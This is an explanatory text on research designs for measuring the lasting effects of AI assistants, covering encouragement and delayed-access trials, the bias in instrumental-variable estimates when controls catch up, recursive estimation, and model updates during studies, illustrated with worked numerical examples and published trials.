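Some instruments that researchers did not randomise come close to an experiment because a company decides who gets an assistant and when. The petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada a built-in AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses this gap to estimate the effect of having access to the tool rather than of using it, partly because AI detectors may be biased. It therefore avoids the detection problem in the complaints study.

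With Australia as the only comparison country, though, an election or a bushfire there could be mistaken for an effect of AI. Change.org could have avoided this by choosing at random which users in each country got the tool first, as Alibaba did with its customer service agents. A company that introduces an assistant gradually has to put people in some order anyway, so randomising that order would add little work.

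## Effects that build up while use keeps changing

A company that randomises the order in which its staff get an assistant has a control group only until everyone has it. Most encouragement designs have a similar limit. Participants get the encouragement email once, but people in both groups keep starting and stopping their use of the assistant for months, and what they learned or forgot in March may still affect their work in June. An instrumental-variable estimate divides the encouragement's effect on outcomes by its effect on use, so researchers who measure outcomes at the end have to decide which period's use to count.

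### An introduction to ChatGPT in 2023

When chatbots were new, one brief encounter could change people's habits for months. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks in early 2023. Between the tasks, a random half had to register for ChatGPT, which they could then use. The other half registered for Overleaf, a document editor, so that both groups had to sign up for something. Noy and Zhang later asked participants whether they had used ChatGPT in their real jobs in the past week.

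| Time since the experiment | ChatGPT group | Controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 34% | 18% | 16 points |
| Two months | 42% | 27% | 15 points |

At two weeks, the ChatGPT group was about twice as likely as the control group to use ChatGPT at work. The ratio fell to 1.6 by two months, but the gap in percentage points hardly changed because use had risen in both groups. Noy and Zhang concluded that not knowing enough about ChatGPT kept many people from using it. The experiment also made people more worried and more excited about AI, but those effects disappeared within two weeks.

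Few people now need such an introduction, so it is harder to create and maintain a difference in use between encouraged people and controls. The difference shrinks when controls find an assistant on their own or when encouraged people lose interest, as many workers with Copilot licences did.

### Dividing a later outcome by later use

Suppose an email raises students' use of an assistant by 30 percentage points in the first month. In the second month, another 20% of the controls start using it and the gap falls to 10 points. Using the assistant this month adds 0.2 standard deviations to a student's test score, and having used it last month adds 0.1. Then:

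month-one ITT = 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06
month-two ITT = 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.05

Dividing the second ITT by the second month's gap gives 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5, but a student who uses the assistant in both months gains only 0.3. The ratio is too high because the numerator includes the lasting benefit to all 30% who started early, while the denominator includes only the 10% whose current use still differs. The exclusion restriction fails because the email affects second-month scores through first-month use as well as through current use.

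If nobody who starts using the assistant stops, the month-two ITT is also 0.30 × 0.3 − 0.20 × 0.2, the early starters' gain minus the gain of the controls who caught up. Dividing by the remaining gap in use, 0.10, gives 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.2, so the benefit to those controls counts against the assistant. *Dynamic LATEs with a Static Instrument* (Ferman and Tecchio, 2023) shows that this ratio gives some effects a negative weight whenever the gap in use has shrunk, even if there are no defiers.

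The estimate can also have the wrong sign. If the assistant adds 0.2 in a student's first month but only 0.1 in the second, perhaps because the novelty wears off, the month-two ITT is 0.30 × 0.1 − 0.20 × 0.2, or −0.01. The ratio is then −0.1, although the assistant helps everyone who uses it.

### Working forward from the first month

We can recover the two effects by starting with the first month, when nobody has any past use. Dividing that month's ITT of 0.06 by the 0.30 gap in use gives an effect of 0.2 for current use. In the second month, current use accounts for 0.10 × 0.2, or 0.02, of the ITT. The remaining 0.03 comes from the 30-point gap in the previous month, so the effect of last month's use is 0.03 / 0.30, or 0.1. The total effect of two months of use is 0.3.

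Let p1, p2 and p3 be the gaps in use in each month, and let e0, e1 and e2 be the effects of use in the current month, one month ago and two months ago. Then:

e0 = ITT1 / p1
e1 = (ITT2 − p2·e0) / p1
e2 = (ITT3 − p3·e0 − p2·e1) / p1

This is a version of the recursive method that Cellini, Ferreira and Rothstein published in 2010 in *The Value of School Facility Investments*. They compared Californian school districts where voters narrowly approved borrowing for school buildings with districts where voters narrowly refused. Chance largely decides such close votes. But a district that narrowly refuses often approves another proposal soon afterwards, so the difference in borrowing between the two groups shrinks. They therefore estimated how the first vote affected later approvals and subtracted the effects of those approvals, year by year. They found that approval raised house prices by about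 6%, mostly over the first two or three years, and that the increase lasted at least a decade.

The method requires the usual assumptions to hold in every month, and the effect of use must depend only on how long ago it took place. A month of use must therefore have the same effect on students who start in May as on those who started in April. If late starters are less interested and gain less, subtracting 0.2 for each of them is wrong.

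Ferman and Tecchio show that the effect can still be bounded without that assumption. If the late starters could gain anything from 0 to 0.4 in their first month, and the email has no delayed effect on students who ignored it at first, then two months of use adds between 0.17 and 0.43. The lower bound is the month-two ITT divided by the month-one gap. Even from that figure, a university could conclude that the assistant helps.

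The formulas also assume that last month's use adds the same amount whether or not the student is still using the assistant. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give reasons to doubt this. Their habituation effect is the difference between experienced and first-time users when both have the algorithm. Their skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost the algorithm and people who never had it. Both effects are 0.1 in the example, but a programmer who practises with an assistant may get better at working with it and worse at working without it.

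This matters when the gap shrinks because people quit. Suppose 20% of the encouraged students stop after a month and end up 0.05 lower than if they had never started, while the 10% who continue gain 0.3. The month-two ITT is 0.10 × 0.3 − 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.02. The recursive method attributes all 0.02 to current use and gives an estimate of zero for last month's use, even though that use helped a third of the early users and harmed the rest. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure.

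Estimates for later months are also less precise, because each depends on the ones before it. If controls caught up completely after one month, the effect of a year's use would be a sum of twelve estimates. Its standard error would be about 3.5 times that of the one-month effect if the errors were unrelated, and larger if they were positively correlated, as is likely when researchers test the same students each month. Cellini and colleagues got more precise results from a single regression on each district's whole history of votes. However, that regression controls for later votes that the first vote may have influenced, which can cause the same bias as adjusting for chatbot use during a trial.

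### Adopting and adopting earlier

If every control who would have responded to the email starts using the assistant in the second month, the gap in use is zero and the ITT is 0.03, or 0.1 per complier. This is the benefit of starting a month earlier. The benefit of using the assistant for two months instead of never using it is still 0.3, but the second month's data alone can't show this because every complier now uses the assistant. The researcher has to add the 0.2 from the first month and assume that it still applies.

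A fading ITT is therefore weak evidence that the benefit has faded. *Instrumental Variables with Time-Varying Exposure* (Angrist, Ferman and colleagues, 2025) examines a trial that assigned 5,179 heart patients to either a procedure that restores blood flow or drug treatment. Between the first and fifth years, the share who had undergone the procedure rose from 80% to 83% in the first group and from 12% to 29% in the second. The ITT on a quality-of-life score fell from 3.2 points to 2.0 over the same period. But after allowing for when each patient had the procedure, Angrist and colleagues estimate a gain of about four points that persisted for five years. Only 670 patients contributed data in the fifth year, so a moderate decline is still possible.

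Delayed-access trials of assistants reach this point sooner. MIT Sloan describes experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer in which some software developers got GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, before their colleagues did. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 4,867 developers and estimated that Copilot increased completed tasks by 26% (standard error 10 percentage points). Once all the developers had access, comparing the same groups could show only whether earlier access still made a difference.

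A firm deciding whether to buy an assistant now or in a year needs to know the effect of a head start. That effect could be badly misleading for a firm deciding whether to buy one at all, because it would be close to zero for an assistant that helps everyone immediately and whose benefits don't grow with practice.

### Instructors at nineteen universities

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial in which the control group had to wait only one term for the AI. The trial ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026 and covered 7,200 students in 55 classes (each one instructor's version of a course), mostly in subjects such as statistics, optimisation and data analysis.

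Before the draw, each instructor proposed a way of using AI in the course. Some designed tutors that held back final answers, and others had students interview simulated clients. Just allowing ChatGPT for homework didn't qualify. Li and colleagues grouped similar classes and assigned about half the instructors in each group to introduce their designs immediately. The others had to wait until they next taught the course. They could then adopt their design, decline to, or enter another draw, and all of them adopted it.

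From the second term on, comparing the original groups would therefore show only whether one instructor's second attempt worked better than another's first. To keep a comparison with classes that had no instructor-designed AI, Li and colleagues recruited new classes each term and included pre-trial exam results in a difference-in-differences regression.

The regression has two variables for AI. One indicates that a class is using its design for the first time, and the other that it first did so in an earlier term. Each has an instrument based on the draw. The first instrument identifies classes assigned to adopt this term and classes that were assigned to wait the last time they ran. The second identifies classes whose turn came earlier. The instruments match what instructors did in all but two classes. One instructor ran out of time to build the tool, and another barely told students about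 it. The main analysis leaves out both classes. The instrumental-variable analyses include them and give similar results.

The table shows the main estimates for a class's first term with AI, in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | Estimate from student records | Estimate from class averages |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on supervised exams without AI | +0.32 (0.13) | +0.26 (0.12) |
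| Engagement | −0.07 (0.14) | −0.05 (0.10) |
| Satisfaction | −0.11 (0.10) | −0.10 (0.09) |

The gain in exam scores is large for an educational intervention, but the 95% interval for the class-level estimate runs from 0.02 to 0.51. Li and colleagues excluded ten of the trial's 67 terms of teaching from the exam analysis because students could have used AI during the assessment. They added this rule after registering the trial, but it is sensible and probably didn't favour either group, since instructors had chosen their assessments before the draw.

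Li and colleagues credit the result to instructors designing the AI for their own students. The trial is evidence that these designs helped, but no group used a centrally designed tool, so we can't tell whether the instructors' involvement made the difference. Waiting instructors attended the same training sessions. If they used what they learned straight away, the estimates are too low, and if they saved their best ideas for the following term, the estimates are too high.

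The trial so far provides little evidence about lasting effects. Only three terms in the eligible data came from a second or third use of a design. Each term also brought new students, so any build-up would be in the instructor's skill and materials. Finding out whether students who learned with these tools do better in their next course would require following those students.

### When the assistant changes during the study

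A chatbot company may replace the model behind its product several times in a year, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a trial. The ITT estimate is still valid when the model changes, but an estimate of the effect of use over a year averages over several assistants.

A model update can also look like an effect that builds up. In the two-month example, suppose that no controls catch up, so the gap stays at 30 points, and that a better model raises the effect of current use from 0.2 to 0.3 in the second month. The ITT then rises from 0.06 to 0.30 × 0.3 + 0.30 × 0.1, or 0.12. A researcher using the recursive method would still subtract 0.2 for current use and conclude that last month's use adds 0.2, when it adds only 0.1. The researcher would credit practice with improvement that came from the new model. The update violates what Angrist and colleagues call wave ignorability, the assumption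 that an extra period of treatment has the same average effect whenever researchers measure it. That assumption is more plausible for a heart procedure than for a chatbot whose model may change during the study.

The researcher could solve the problem by encouraging a second random group for the first time in the second month. Its members would have the new model but no past use, so their results would give the correct 0.3 for current use. Subtracting 0.30 × 0.3 from 0.12 leaves 0.03, and last month's use again adds 0.1. Ferman and Tecchio suggest using a second lottery in this way, but this works only if the people who respond to it gain about as much as those whose effects the researcher is subtracting.

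Researchers can also prevent the assistant from changing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists updates during a study among the threats to its conclusions and recommends fixing the model version. Researchers can do this when they build the assistant themselves, but not when participants use a public chatbot. But in longer trials, a fixed assistant will seem to become less useful if the control group can use rivals that keep improving.

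In the trial at the 19 universities, instructors were free to adjust their tools as they saw how students used them. The treatment was a term of teaching with a tool that its designer kept revising, so fixing the version would have defeated the trial's purpose. Researchers running such a trial can at least record what changed and when.

### Designs for outcomes a year away

| Design | Comparison it allows months later | Main difficulty |
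|---|---|---|
| One encouragement | Groups that once differed in use and may no longer do so | Controls catch up |
| Repeated random encouragement | New and continuing users in the same month | People may tire of the messages or payments |
| Delayed access | Access against no access until the last group joins, then only a head start | Long waits are hard to maintain |
| Random start and stop dates | New users, continuing users, people who have stopped and people who never started | Researchers must control access |

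Researchers can repeat the encouragement by randomizing again each month, so that over two months some people get two emails, some get one and some get none. This makes the difference in use between encouraged and unencouraged people last longer, but the effect of continued use is still hard to estimate. In *Dynamic Local Average Treatment Effects*, Sojitra and Syrgkanis (2024) study trials in which only the people encouraged in a given period can use the treatment during it. They show that researchers can estimate the effect of treatment in a single period from such a trial, but need another assumption to estimate the effect of treatment in both periods. One sufficient assumption is that people's gains in one period are unrelated to whether they comply in the next. This fails if the students who benefited most from an assistant in April are the most likely to use it again in May. Public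 chatbots also don't meet the access condition, because anyone can use one without an invitation.

Delayed access is easier to defend to participants because everyone eventually gets the assistant. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026) describes a planned study that would follow pupils through high school and beyond. Its preferred design gives the system to a random half of classes or schools. If that proves impractical, all the schools would get it in successive waves, which the paper describes as likely to seem fairer. The choice matters a great deal for later outcomes because, with waves, most of the pupils might use the system at some point, and the only ones who never did would be those who left before their school's turn.

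Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising when people start and stop using an algorithm, alongside groups that always or never have it. Their design suits tools that an employer or hospital controls, such as software that advises doctors. Researchers could use it to test whether people who lose an assistant do worse than people who never had one, which they can't learn by giving some people a head start or encouraging people once.

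All of these designs need a record of AI use in every month, including use of rival assistants. Suppose that controls can't get the assistant under study, but 20% of them start using an equally good rival in the second month. The gap in use would be 30 points in both months according to the company's logs, but the gap in use of any AI would fall to 10 points in the second. The ITT would fall from 0.06 to 0.05, as before. A researcher who relied on the logs would subtract 0.30 × 0.2 for current use, get −0.01, and conclude that last month's use had lowered scores by about 0.03 when it had raised them by 0.1.

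The records should also continue after any payment or free licence ends, because people may keep their new habits, as Zhao and colleagues' participants reported doing.
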